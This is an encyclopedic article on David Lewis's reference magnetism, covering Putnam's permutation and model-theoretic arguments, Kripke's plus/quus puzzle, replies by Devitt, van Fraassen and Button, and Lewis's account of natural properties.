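# Reference magnetism: natural properties as a constraint on deviant interpretations

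## How the use of words leaves their reference open

Reference magnetism is a thesis in the philosophy of language about why words refer to what they do, which the American philosopher David Lewis set out in papers of 1983 and 1984. On this view, the way people use a word narrows down what it could refer to, and if several candidates remain, the word refers to the most natural of them. For example, "green" refers to the class of green things rather than to some patchwork class that happens to contain every green thing anyone has looked at so far. Lewis was replying to arguments by two other American philosophers, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that use alone leaves reference wide open. More recently, the same preference for the simplest candidate has come up in AI safety, in work on how to carry an AI's goals from one model of the world to another.

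Nobody doubts that 'London' refers to London. The puzzle is what makes it do so, since the word is a sound or a row of marks, and nothing in the sound or the marks connects them to a city. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) starts from a challenge by the philosopher Jerry Fodor: when physicists finish their list of the basic properties of things, spin and charge may be on it, but "aboutness" surely won't be. If words really are about things, some other kind of fact must make it so, and a good explanation would identify that fact without relying on the notions of meaning and reference.

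One way to meet the challenge starts with single words. Causal chains run from the city to people's uses of its name, so perhaps reference is just the right sort of causal chain, and sentences get their meanings from the words in them. Lewis and the American philosopher Donald Davidson, among others, worked in the opposite direction, from sentences to words. The arguments in this section raise problems for their approach.

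### From whole sentences to single words

People assert, accept, reject and act on sentences, and nobody uses the word 'very' by itself to tell anyone anything. So anyone who wants to explain meaning by use starts with evidence about which sentences speakers accept in which circumstances. To get from that evidence to the meaning of a word, they need a systematic account of what each word contributes to the sentences it occurs in.

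In the simplest case, an interpretation starts with a domain, the collection of things under discussion. It assigns to each name one thing in the domain, the name's referent, and to each predicate (an expression such as 'runs' or 'is flat') a set of things in the domain, the predicate's extension. The sentence 'Billy runs' is then true on the interpretation if the referent of 'Billy' belongs to the extension of 'runs', and false otherwise. Fuller versions assign each predicate a property, or an extension for each way the world might be, so that every sentence gets a truth condition, meaning the circumstances in which it would be true.

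Interpretations are easy to construct. Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, offers one on which 'the Earth is flat' is true because 'Earth' names his frisbee and the extension of 'is flat' contains only that frisbee. This involves no logical mistake, but it isn't the interpretation that fits English as people speak it, which raises the question of why.

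The obvious problem with the frisbee interpretation is that it fits badly, since it makes the sentence 'the Earth is flat' true and English speakers reject that sentence. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* defines fit generally as the extent to which the meanings an interpretation yields for whole sentences conform to speakers' dispositions to use those sentences. Because fit depends only on whole sentences, an interpretation can assign anything to the individual words without fitting any worse, as long as the sentence meanings still conform to those dispositions.

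Interpretationism is the view that words mean what the best overall interpretation of their users assigns to them. An interpretationist first collects data about sentences, in terms that don't presuppose what the words mean, and then looks for the interpretation that best accounts for the data. Williams points out two attractions of this view. It covers every word in the same way, including the prepositions, intensifiers and connectives for which it is hard to imagine a causal chain. It can also adopt whatever semantic theory linguists end up with, since it only adds a claim about what makes that theory correct.

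Interpretationists disagree about what the data are. Lewis's own version used conventions, pairing a sentence with a certain content if the community has a convention of uttering the sentence only when one believes that content. A second version is easier to work with, and Putnam's arguments apply to it most directly. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, introduces it with the example of a detective who says 'Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other'. The detective is both proposing a hypothesis and giving a new name its referent, whoever did those things. If he decides that a couple committed the murders, 'Jack' and 'Jill' can gain their referents together, as the pair who make the whole story true. If nobody did exactly what he described, whoever came closest will serve as the referent.

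This explains how new words get their referents from old ones, but not how the old ones get theirs. Global descriptivism enlarges the family to include the entire vocabulary, so that the correct interpretation is whichever one makes a community's total theory true. Lewis left "total theory" vague. Williams takes it to be the sum of everyday platitudes, the sentences people find too obvious to question, while Putnam had in mind an ideal science that has passed every test. Here it matters only that the data are a stock of sentences and that the interpretation has to make them true.

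At this point the trouble starts, because there are far too many interpretations that do it.

### Swapping the referents

Suppose a world contains three things: Billy, the Taj Mahal, and a horse without a name. Billy and the horse are running. The language has two names, 'Billy' and 'the Taj Mahal', and one predicate, 'runs'. On the ordinary interpretation, 'Billy' refers to Billy, 'the Taj Mahal' refers to the Taj Mahal, and the extension of 'runs' contains Billy and the horse.

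In his version of the argument, Williams swaps the referents, so that 'Billy' refers to the Taj Mahal and 'the Taj Mahal' refers to Billy. He leaves the horse where it is. If nothing else changed, 'Billy runs' would become false, since the Taj Mahal is not running. He therefore makes the same swap in the extension of 'runs', which then contains the Taj Mahal and the horse.

| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
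|---|---|---|
| Billy runs | True: Billy is in the extension | True: the Taj Mahal is in the new extension |
| The Taj Mahal runs | False: the Taj Mahal is not in it | False: Billy is not in the new one |
| Billy is the Taj Mahal | False: two different things | False: the same two things |
| Something runs | True: Billy, for one | True: the Taj Mahal, for one |
| Everything runs | False: the Taj Mahal is left out | False: Billy is left out |
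| Something other than Billy runs | True: the horse | True: the horse |
| Everything except the Taj Mahal runs | True: Billy and the horse | True: the Taj Mahal and the horse |

On the swapped interpretation, 'runs' applies to whatever takes a runner's place after the swap. This change cancels the change in what the name refers to, so the sentence keeps its truth value. The reply that buildings don't run is correct but irrelevant, since it uses 'runs' in its ordinary sense.

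They cancel in general, too. Let φ be any permutation of the domain, that is, a rule that sends each thing in the domain to a thing in the domain, with exactly one thing sent to each. If a name ordinarily refers to *a*, let it now refer to φ(*a*). If a predicate ordinarily applies to certain things, let it now apply to exactly the things φ sends them to. Suppose '*N*' ordinarily refers to *a*. Then '*N* is *P*' is true on the new interpretation just when φ sends something to which '*P*' ordinarily applies to φ(*a*). Since φ sends only *a* to φ(*a*), this holds just when '*P*' ordinarily applies to *a*, and so just when the sentence is true on the ordinary interpretation.

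Complex sentences keep their truth values too. The truth value of a sentence built with 'not', 'and' or 'or' depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed. For 'something' and 'everything', the things that satisfy a description on the new interpretation are the images of the things that satisfied it before, so if some, all or none satisfied it before, the same is true now. Williams (2005) gives the proof step by step in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, for predicates with any number of places and quantifiers of any kind.

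Three things can be permuted in six ways, one of which leaves everything in place. Ten things, each with its own name, can be permuted in 3,628,800 ways, and each permutation gives an interpretation of the language. The ordinary interpretation is one of these, and all the others agree with it on the truth value of every sentence. So as far as those truth values go, 'London' could refer to Sydney or to anything else.

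The swap also works when the facts vary. Fit concerns the circumstances in which speakers would accept a sentence, so the new interpretation must also match the old one in situations where Billy is sitting down. To ensure this, we can let 'runs' apply, in each possible situation, to the images of the things that run in that situation. If Billy sits down, the Taj Mahal is no longer in the new extension, and 'Billy runs' is false on both interpretations.

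Putnam gave a hand-made example of this in his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). It concerns 'a cat is on a mat'. He reinterprets 'cat' and 'mat' by cases:

- where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, 'cat' applies to cherries and 'mat' to trees;
- where some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on any tree, both words apply to what they ordinarily do;
- in all other situations 'cat' applies to cherries and 'mat' to quarks.

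In the first case, the reinterpreted sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. In the second, it is true because a cat is on a mat, as on the ordinary interpretation. In the third, it is false because no cherry is on a quark. The ordinary sentence is also false there, since the third case covers exactly the situations in which no cat is on a mat. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same situations on both interpretations. Yet in a world like ours, which has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, the reinterpreted word 'cat' applies to cherries.

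In his thesis Williams extends the result to a formal semantics for richer languages, with tense, possibility and words like 'I', whose referent depends on who is speaking. He finds two frameworks in which the argument fails. One is Davidson's own kind of theory, which pairs each sentence with a statement of the form "'Billy runs' is true if and only if Billy runs". In the other, the content of a sentence is a structure with the referents of its words as parts, so swapping Billy for the Taj Mahal changes the content of 'Billy runs'. Williams treats this second framework as a way out worth pursuing, but the interpretationist would need facts about use that favour a structure containing Billy over one containing the Taj Mahal. Existing accounts of use, including Lewis's conventions, don't supply facts that fine-grained, so the choice between structures is as open as the choice between referents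 was.

Speakers' acceptance of the sentence "'Billy' refers to Billy" does not settle what 'Billy' refers to either, because a deviant interpretation can make that sentence true by reinterpreting 'refers' along with everything else.

Some looseness in reference is harmless. Lewis accepts a moderate kind, using an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. Newton's word 'mass' corresponds about equally well to two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes, and perhaps nothing settles which of them he was talking about. Those two quantities have a great deal in common, whereas the permutation argument allows rival referents as different as a man and a mausoleum, and puts no limit on how different they can be. But the argument depends on interpretationism. Someone who thinks a causal chain fixes the referent of 'Billy' directly, before any sentences are considered, has no reason to grant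 that the swapped interpretation is as good.

### A model made from the sentences alone

Putnam also argued for this conclusion using a theorem of mathematical logic. A theory here is a set of sentences. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and a model of it is an interpretation on which all its sentences are true. In 1949 the American logician Leon Henkin published a proof that every consistent theory in the standard logic of names, predicates, 'something' and 'everything' has a model. His proof is more useful here than the theorem alone because it shows how to build the model.

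Williams illustrates it with a theory of two sentences, 'something is a dog' and 'something is not a dog'. The recipe first supplies each claim of existence with a named witness. Call them 'Fido' and 'Betsy', and add the sentences 'Fido is a dog' and 'Betsy is not a dog'. Next it fills the theory out until every question that the language can pose has an answer: for each sentence, add either it or its negation, taking care to avoid contradiction. The choices here are partly arbitrary. The original theory leaves open how many things there are, and the easiest course is to add that there are only Fido and Betsy. (In a less simple case the additions bring new claims of existence, which need new witnesses, and one has to go back and forth between the two steps, possibly for ever.)

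The last step makes a domain out of the names themselves, sorted into bundles. Two names go in the same bundle just when the enlarged theory contains the sentence that they stand for the same thing. Here there are two bundles, one holding 'Fido' and one holding 'Betsy', since Fido is a dog and Betsy is not. Each name refers to its own bundle, and 'dog' applies to a bundle just when the theory contains the sentence 'a is a dog' for some name a in that bundle. So 'dog' applies to the first bundle and not to the second, and every sentence of the theory is true.

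Any two objects can replace the bundles of names in the domain, and Williams uses the numbers 0 and 1. 'Dog' now applies only to 0, so 'something is a dog' is true because of 0, and 'something is not a dog' is true because of 1. The names 'Fido' and 'Betsy' are no longer needed. A longer theory, even one that included all of common sense, would need a larger domain, but we could still fill it with any objects, such as atoms, fish or numbers.

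We get the swapped interpretation by scrambling the ordinary one, whereas Henkin's recipe uses only a list of sentences, not their ordinary meanings. This difference matters once a longer description counts against an interpretation.

The theorem also assumes less than the permutation argument, which shows that a theory true on the ordinary interpretation is true on many others. Henkin's construction needs only consistency, so it yields a true interpretation even for a theory that is false as ordinarily understood. In a world that consists of two stones, the theory 'something is a dog, something is not' is false, but it comes out true if 'dog' applies to one of the stones. This is why Lewis writes that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The first 'almost' excludes worlds with too few things to make the theory true, and the second excludes inconsistent theories. If, as global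 descriptivism holds, any interpretation that makes a community's total theory true is a correct one, it is almost impossible for that theory to be false. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam did not accept radical indeterminacy and took it to be a reductio of the realism he was attacking.

However, Henkin's model guarantees less about sentences outside the theory, which may not keep their ordinary truth values. The filling-out step settled on exactly two things, though nothing in the theory required this, and a different choice would have given a different model. This doesn't help a global descriptivist, who holds that the total theory is all the data there is. To keep the ordinary truth value of every sentence, one would have to start the construction from a correspondingly complete theory.

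Sud describes one more construction that Putnam used, which falls between these two. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, another standard result about the same logic, one can cut an uncountably large domain down to a countable part (one whose members could be listed as first, second, third and so on) without changing the truth value of any sentence. There are uncountably many real numbers, but after the cut, 'real number' applies only to a gerrymandered countable selection of them.

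These arguments are associated with Putnam, but he was not the first to find them. In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman made essentially the second point against Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that, given enough objects, one can always find relations among them with the required structure. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that a field linguist could not tell from behaviour whether a foreign word referred to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. John Wallace worked out the permutation argument explicitly in the mid-1970s, and Field and Davidson discussed it before Putnam made it famous.

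### Plus and quus

The discussion so far has assumed that use fixes what whole sentences mean. Kripke's puzzle, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), challenges that assumption. He presented it as an argument that struck him while reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, and did not claim that Wittgenstein would have approved of the wording.

Suppose a person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Everybody has some such limit, having done finitely many sums, and 57 is merely convenient. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5. The sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic and agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. What he disputes is that the person's sign '+' ever stood for the sum. Perhaps it stood for another function, quus:

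*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same answer for any two numbers up to 56, so both give 112 for 56 and 56. They differ at 68 and 57. If the person has always meant quus by '+', they must answer 5 to go on as before. Nobody believes the person meant quus, and Kripke doesn't ask anyone to, but his sceptic asks what makes it false: "Who is to say that this is not the function I previously meant by '+'?"

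The person's past answers don't settle whether they meant addition or quaddition, because by hypothesis every one of them is both the right sum and the right "quum". Nor did the person decide in advance to answer 125 to this particular question. It seems more promising to point to a general procedure for adding two numbers, which is to count out a heap of each size, push the heaps together and count the result. But the person has also counted only finitely many heaps. Kripke's sceptic proposes that by 'count' the person meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5.

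General laws seem to offer an even better reply to the sceptic. Anyone who knows arithmetic accepts that adding one to *y* always adds one to the sum, and quus breaks that law at 57. In a footnote, Kripke's sceptic answers that 'always' has also been applied only finitely many times, and perhaps means 'for all numbers below a certain bound'. This looks like the sceptic's weakest move but is probably the most consequential, since it extends the doubt from an arithmetical sign to the logical words. Sud reports that the philosopher Theodore Sider later raised the same doubt about 'everything' in its own right.

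The person never worked out 68 + 57 but would have answered 125 if asked, and that disposition is also a fact about the person. Kripke's sceptic has several replies to an appeal to dispositions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* groups under three heads. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that nobody could even read them out, so no one has any disposition to answer questions about their sum. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a person who regularly forgets to carry does not thereby mean some third function under which those answers are correct. Third, a disposition is a fact about what the person *would* say, while meaning plus by '+' determines what the person *ought* to say.

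Philosophers still dispute whether meaning involves an "ought" in any sense that dispositions can't capture, and a defender of dispositions can try to discount a person's errors as interference. The reply from finitude needs fewer controversial premises, and Sud rests his streamlined version of the argument on it alone. If plus and quus diverge only beyond any number a human being could ever write down, the two functions fit all of a person's dispositions equally well, errors and obligations aside.

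The sceptic grants the person perfect memory of everything they ever did, said or thought, and claims that there was still no fact about which function they intended. Addition is only the clearest case. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the same example and presents the problem as one for linguistic expressions in general. For instance, a person has applied 'green' to finitely many things, and many classes contain all of those things but differ from the class of green things in other cases. The best-known is the class of 'grue' things, which are green up to some date and blue after it.

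### Two places where use runs out

Sud separates the two kinds of argument by splitting the simple form of interpretationism into two claims. The first is that speakers' dispositions fix the meanings of their sentences, and the second is that those meanings fix the meanings of the words. Kripke's puzzle challenges the first claim and Putnam's arguments challenge the second.

In sentence-level indeterminacy, rival interpretations give some sentence different truth values. For example, '68 + 57 = 125' is true under the plus interpretation and false under the quus interpretation, and the puzzle arises because no one had yet used that sentence. In word-level indeterminacy, the interpretations differ only in what the words stand for. 'Billy runs' is true under both the ordinary interpretation and the swapped one, and so is every other sentence that is true under the ordinary interpretation.

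More use would therefore help with only one of the two gaps. Speakers with unlimited time and memory who never made mistakes would have a settled response to every sum, however long, and quus would fit their use badly. Sud mentions such an idealisation as one way a philosopher might try to answer Kripke. But these speakers would still accept 'Billy runs' in exactly the circumstances in which the swapped interpretation makes it true, so no amount of further talk could distinguish that interpretation from the ordinary one.

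The other direction is more hopeful, because anything that fixed the reference of words directly would also fix the truth conditions of sentences. An interpretation determines a sentence's truth condition from what it assigns to the parts. If '+' refers to the plus function, '68 + 57 = 125' is true whether or not anyone has ever considered it. A constraint on what single words can refer to, in addition to fit, would therefore bear on both gaps.

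## The view that nothing beyond use fixes reference

Putnam thought that no proposed constraint could narrow reference down further than use does, because the reference of the words that state the constraint is as open as that of any others. Kripke's Wittgenstein, the position Kripke drew from Wittgenstein without endorsing it, is a similar view about the meanings of whole sentences. On both views, what people say is still meaningful, and an account of understanding should start from the conditions under which speakers are entitled to assert a sentence, rather than from a relation between words and things.

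### An ideal theory that cannot be false

Putnam argued against a view he called metaphysical realism. It holds that the world consists of things that exist independently of our minds and languages, that words stand in a definite relation of reference to those things, and that even the best theory people could ever have might therefore be false. *Realism and Reason* (Putnam 1977) attacks the last of these claims. Putnam imagined a theory that is complete and consistent, gets every observation right as far as anyone can tell, and is as simple, elegant and plausible as anyone could wish. According to the realist, this theory could still be false.

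But the theory is consistent, so by a stronger form of Henkin's theorem there is an interpretation that makes it true and has the things in the world as its domain. (Putnam assumes that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory says so.)

The realist will say that this isn't the intended interpretation, and Putnam asks what 'intended' adds. It can't be agreement with observation. If there seems to be a cow in front of someone at a certain time, the ideal theory says that there is one, and Putnam's interpretation makes that sentence true. Nor can it be simplicity or elegance, he thinks, since the theory already has those. (These are virtues of a set of sentences, however, and Putnam doesn't ask whether an interpretation could have them too.)

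Causation is the obvious candidate for what fixes reference beyond use. Cats cause people to say 'cat', whereas the things that Putnam's interpretation assigns to the word may have no connection with anyone saying it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam had earlier relied on causality to connect language to reality. By 1977 he thought it didn't help, because how 'causes' gets its referent is as puzzling as how 'cat' does. Holding up a sign that reads 'cow' doesn't single out one relation between the sign and some animals, and holding up another sign that reads 'refers' or 'causes' doesn't either.

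The swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal shows how this works. Suppose we add "'Billy' refers to what causes people to say 'Billy'" to the accepted sentences, and that Billy does cause this. If we swap the two referents, keep words and utterances fixed, and adjust the extension of 'causes' as we adjusted that of 'runs', then 'causes' applies to the Taj Mahal and people's uses of 'Billy', because it ordinarily applies to Billy and those uses. If we adjust 'refers' in the same way, the added sentence is true on the swapped interpretation, along with all the others. We can reinterpret the statement of any other constraint in the same way, so each is "just more theory", the phrase that gives the argument its name.

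### Truth inside a theory

Putnam concluded that the metaphysical realist's picture is incoherent. He still held that 'cow' refers to cows, and rejected only the idea that reference connects words to a world considered apart from every theory. He called the view he kept internal realism. It is a scientific account in which speakers build a symbolic representation of their surroundings, and the notion of reference helps explain why using language gets them what they want.

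For this he needed an account of understanding that makes no use of reference, since otherwise the argument would start again. He adopted the philosopher Michael Dummett's view that someone understands a sentence by knowing what would verify it. Dummett modelled this on the intuitionists, a school of mathematicians who hold that a mathematical statement is true if there is a constructive proof of it. Putnam insisted that the account must also cover the sentences that describe verifications. If verification rested on a layer of hard facts, such as a person's sense experiences, one could ask which past experiences a word refers to, and that would be as hard to answer as the question about cows.

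A critic can still use Putnam's argument against him. An ideal theory that includes "'cow' refers to cows" is true on endlessly many interpretations, so how does he know that 'cow' refers to cows? Putnam replies that the sentence follows from how the theory defines 'refers', and that the question whether a theory has a unique intended interpretation has no absolute answer. Its words have one intended interpretation when viewed from within the theory, but may have several when viewed from within a different theory.

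Putnam also had a reason for giving up the realist's picture that doesn't involve absurd referents. Imagine a world consisting only of a straight line. On one description, the line contains points as well as segments. On another, there are only segments, and talk of points is shorthand for talk of sets of converging segments. A third allows only segments of rational length, which makes the objects countable rather than uncountable. If these descriptions are equally good, as Putnam thinks, even the number of things in the world depends on the description. A translator can also choose freely how to put 'point' into the language of segments, for example by using sets of segments with lengths that are negative powers of 2, or sets of segments with lengths that are negative powers of 3. But this looseness is much closer to that of Newton's 'mass' than to that of a name that might stand for a mausoleum,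 and a realist can accept it.

Lewis called internal realism "realism feigned" because he thought internal realists speak exactly as realists do, but without intending to describe the world as being one way rather than another. He saw that they would deny this, since a realist would deny it too. He also thought that Putnam's argument, even if sound, would leave most of realism standing. The world would still have parts, the parts would still fall into classes, and a theory would still be true or false on a given interpretation whatever the evidence for it. The only trouble would be that too many interpretations counted as intended. On Lewis's reading, Putnam's strongest position would be to accept all this and say that evidence matters only in determining which interpretations are intended.

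### Dispositions, mistakes and other people

The most popular reply to Kripke's sceptic is that a person's dispositions settle whether they meant plus or quus. The three objections to this view (finitude, error and the 'ought') all have natural responses, and much of Kripke's case consists of his answers to those responses.

A defender of this view might respond to the problem of finitude by appealing to what the person would say if they had unlimited time and memory. Kripke replies that nobody knows what would happen to a person whose brain had grown large enough to hold numbers of any length, and perhaps they would go mad. The defender wants to say that such a person, if able to carry out their intentions, would give the sum. But that is true only if they intended addition, which is the point in dispute.

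Mistakes cause a similar difficulty. To say that someone who always forgets to carry still means addition, we need to separate the dispositions that reflect their meaning from those that interfere, but defining interference as whatever makes their answers depart from the function they mean would be circular. Defenders point out that physicists also idealise without circularity, as when the simplest gas law ignores the size of the molecules. The comparison helps only if psychologists can describe an idealised adding mechanism without first deciding that it is for adding.

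Kripke's objection about 'ought' would apply even if our dispositions were infinite and free of error. A defender of the dispositional view can answer that the 'ought' comes from the person's wish to speak the truth. On that view, the meaning of '+' only has to settle which answers are true, and the sceptic has only the other two objections left.

Kripke also dismissed the suggestion that we should prefer the 'plus' hypothesis because it is simpler. Simplicity can guide a choice between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be right or wrong about, and his sceptic denies that there is one. This is a good reply to someone who offers simplicity as evidence of what a person meant, but it doesn't work against philosophers like Lewis, for whom something like simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

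The sceptical solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean plus. It then describes when people are entitled to say that someone does, and why saying so is useful. Jones may say that he means addition by '+' when he feels confident that he can answer new sums correctly, though others may correct him. Smith may say it of Jones if Jones's answers agree often enough with those Smith is inclined to give, and if Smith can see the exceptions as slips in the ordinary procedure. If Jones starts answering 5 to every sum involving large numbers, Smith will stop saying it. The practice is useful because people depend on each other's answers, as a shopper depends on the grocer to count apples as she does.

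The account depends on other people. For a person considered in isolation, whatever seems right is right, so "right" has no meaning. (Kripke allows that we can describe Robinson Crusoe as following rules on his island, but then we are applying our own community's tests to him.) The account also reverses the usual explanation of agreement. According to Kripke's Wittgenstein, it is a brute fact that people give the same answers, and this agreement entitles them to say of one another that they have grasped addition. We would ordinarily say that they agree because they have all grasped it.

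But Smith and Jones have compared only finitely many answers, and the sceptic can ask what makes 'agree' mean agreement and not something quus-like. The reply has to be that 'agree', like every other word, has only conditions of assertion, so the solution must also apply to the language in which it is stated, as Putnam's verificationism does. Kripke credits Dummett with the observation that Wittgenstein replaced truth conditions with conditions of assertion. That replacement raises a serious problem, because whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means. If there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how there could be facts about which sentences are true, including the sentence 'there are no facts about meaning'.

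### Conforming to a constraint

The usual realist reply to Putnam comes from the philosopher Michael Devitt, and Lewis gave it a general form. Putnam treated a constraint as a sentence that the correct interpretation has to make true, but Lewis replied that the interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself. On the swapped interpretation, the sentence about what causes people to say 'Billy' is true only because 'causes' no longer stands for causation. 'Billy' refers to the Taj Mahal on that interpretation, and the Taj Mahal doesn't cause anyone to say 'Billy'. So if there is a causal constraint on reference, the swapped interpretation violates it, even though it makes every statement of the constraint true.

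Lewis thought that people miss this distinction because they regard reference as something speakers do. He took the main lesson of the paradox to be that what speakers say and think doesn't settle what they refer to, or even how that gets settled. Since language rests on convention, it is tempting to suppose that speakers make a theory of reference true by somehow adopting it. If they did, any constraint would be one more thing they say or think, and Putnam would be right.

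Lewis also complained that Putnam applied the argument selectively. Putnam thought it didn't threaten people who claim a mysterious direct grasp of things, and objected only that their view is unscientific. But the words 'directly grasps' are as easy to reinterpret as 'causes'. Perhaps Putnam exempted these people because they don't think speakers fix reference by stipulation. If so, Lewis replied, a philosopher who believes only in natural causes can claim the same exemption.

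This answers the claim that no further constraint could help, since that claim depends on treating every constraint as a sentence, but it doesn't show that there is a constraint. Lewis started from the premise that Putnam's conclusion is incredible and inferred that some constraint must exist, "whether or not we can find out what it is". A sceptic who rejects the premise can ask him to show that the words of his reply have determinate referents, and can then ask the same about whatever he says next. Lewis admitted that nobody can win this exchange against the sceptic, but added that the person who loses may still have given the correct account of reference, in words that refer determinately because of the constraint they describe.

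Nobody else, including Putnam, could meet the demand either, since 'verified' and 'ideal' are also words. He uses the word 'cow' to explain what 'cow' refers to, and it is hard to see why a realist should not use 'causes' to explain how 'causes' refers. Putnam answers that he has already explained how people understand 'cow', through verification, whereas the realist explains understanding through reference and so has no words to use until reference is settled. This answer works against a realist who explains understanding that way. But Putnam said that a correspondence between words and things is compatible with explaining understanding by use, so a realist could accept his theory of understanding and add a causal constraint on reference.

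The challenge has a more troublesome version. Let causation* be the relation that 'causes' stands for on the swapped interpretation. That interpretation violates the causal constraint but conforms to a causal* constraint. What makes causation, and not causation*, the relation that fixes reference? Lewis can't say that speakers chose causation. He can say that this is just how reference works, or that causation is in itself a better candidate than causation*, which is close to what he says about natural properties.

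### Whether anything is left to explain

Bas van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox: Metaphysical Realism Revamped and Evaded*, agrees with Lewis that Putnam's argument fails, but thinks no constraint is needed to block it. He thinks the mistake is to equate 'true' with 'true on some interpretation'. Suppose a language's only non-logical word is 'water', and a theory in that language says, for every number, that at least that many things are water and at least that many are not. If the world is infinite, the theory is true on some interpretation. But if there are only finitely many samples of water, the theory is false, because 'water' in our language refers to water.

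Putnam would ask how we know that 'cat' denotes cats. Van Fraassen answers that "'cat' denotes cats" is a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, since English could have developed so that 'cat' denoted gnats, but English speakers can't coherently deny it. On his view, the worry that 'green' may not apply to some green things is therefore a pseudo-problem. Whether 'cat' is a word for cats is a real question when Piet, who speaks Dutch, asks it in Dutch, because he could be wrong about the answer and has to study English speakers to find out. The same question is trivial when Jane, an English speaker, asks it in English.

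He also rejects the question that led Lewis to global descriptivism, namely how the oldest words got their referents if new words get theirs from old ones. He argues that an adequate theory of how language grows would also cover its earliest stages, and that finding one is a job for science.

Van Fraassen is persuasive about a speaker's own words, but less so about other people's. Piet's question has a right answer, presumably because of something about Jane and her surroundings, and an interpretationist wants to know what. All of Jane's dispositions to accept sentences fit the swapped interpretation as well as the ordinary one, so Piet can't find the answer by studying which sentences she accepts unless something else counts against the swap. Van Fraassen grants that anthropologists working only from recordings of an unknown language could never reach a unique translation.

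Putnam's defenders have tried to strengthen his reply to causal theorists. Lampronti argues that if the causal theory of reference is empirical, it belongs to total science and can be reinterpreted along with the rest, and if it isn't, it amounts to magic. As it stands, the first half of this dilemma repeats the step that Devitt and Lewis rejected, because a theory can be empirical and still describe a mechanism that works whatever anyone says about it. Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, defends a version of Putnam's argument that Putnam later aimed at indirect realism, the view that people perceive outer things only by way of something inner. He advises causal theorists to become direct realists about perception rather than give up the causal theory.

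Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, accepts that a causal constraint, if legitimate, would greatly weaken Putnam's argument, though it couldn't fix reference to things without causes, such as numbers. But he thinks that realists who hold that even an ideal theory might be *radically* false are still in trouble, because in his view this doubt leads to an incoherent doubt about meaning. If everything in our best theory could be wrong, so could whatever it says about how words refer, and the realist can no longer be sure that the words used to express the doubt are about anything in particular. Button finds Putnam's internal realism no better than this kind of realism and ends up, as he says, somewhere vaguely between the two.

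A realist can avoid Button's difficulty by making only the weaker claim that an ideal theory might be false in some respects while people's words still refer more or less as they always did. Even this claim requires a constraint strong enough to make a well-supported theory false on every acceptable interpretation. For example, van Fraassen's theory of water is false if 'water' must refer to water. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Lewis wanted this kind of constraint, one that would make some sentences false that would otherwise be true.

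## Lewis's view that natural properties make better referents

Lewis looked for this constraint in the candidates for reference themselves. Some classes have members that are alike, while others are arbitrary collections, and he proposed that words tend to refer to the first kind. This proposal requires a distinction between properties that doesn't depend on anyone's language or interests, and Lewis had reasons unrelated to language for believing in such a distinction.

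### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) takes a property to be any class of things, however miscellaneous, and to have the property is to belong to the class. (He believed in merely possible things as well as actual ones, so the class of donkeys includes donkeys that don't exist in our world.) An electron and a cathedral, for example, share the property of belonging to the class that contains just the two of them. Properties in this sense can't account for similarity, because any two things share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others, whether the two are perfect duplicates or nothing like each other.

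Lewis therefore counted only a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other because they share it, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue. The opposite of 'natural' here is 'arbitrary' or 'gerrymandered', not 'man-made'. People who use the word this way also think that green would have been more natural than grue even if there had never been intelligent life.

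Naturalness comes in degrees, and the perfectly natural properties are at the top of the scale. Lewis left it to physicists to discover these. His examples were mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks (physical quantities unrelated to sight or taste). He thought that a list of which things have which perfectly natural properties would describe the world completely. We can define the less natural properties from the perfectly natural ones, and the longer the definition has to be, the less natural the property.

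Lewis didn't commit himself on what makes a property natural. David Armstrong, who convinced him that the distinction between natural and other properties was legitimate, believed in universals, which are wholly present in each thing that has them, so that two golden things would literally have something in common. Lewis thought universals could explain what makes a property natural, but that one could also treat naturalness, or resemblance between things, as a fact with no further explanation.

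Naturalness helped Lewis define what it is for two things to be exactly alike. Such duplicates need not share all their properties, since two electrons might be perfect duplicates even if only one is within five feet of a proton. Sider (2024), in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, explains that, on Lewis's definition, duplicates have the same perfectly natural properties, and we can pair off their parts so that corresponding parts also have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations.

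Similarity that falls short of duplication is harder to define. One might measure how unlike two things are by adding up the naturalness of the properties that only one of them has, but being equilateral is a very natural property of triangles. A triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 1.01 metres might therefore count as less like an equilateral triangle than like one with sides of 1, 1 and 1.1 metres, which is surely wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems of this kind, and "natural properties make for similarity" may be only a rough truth.

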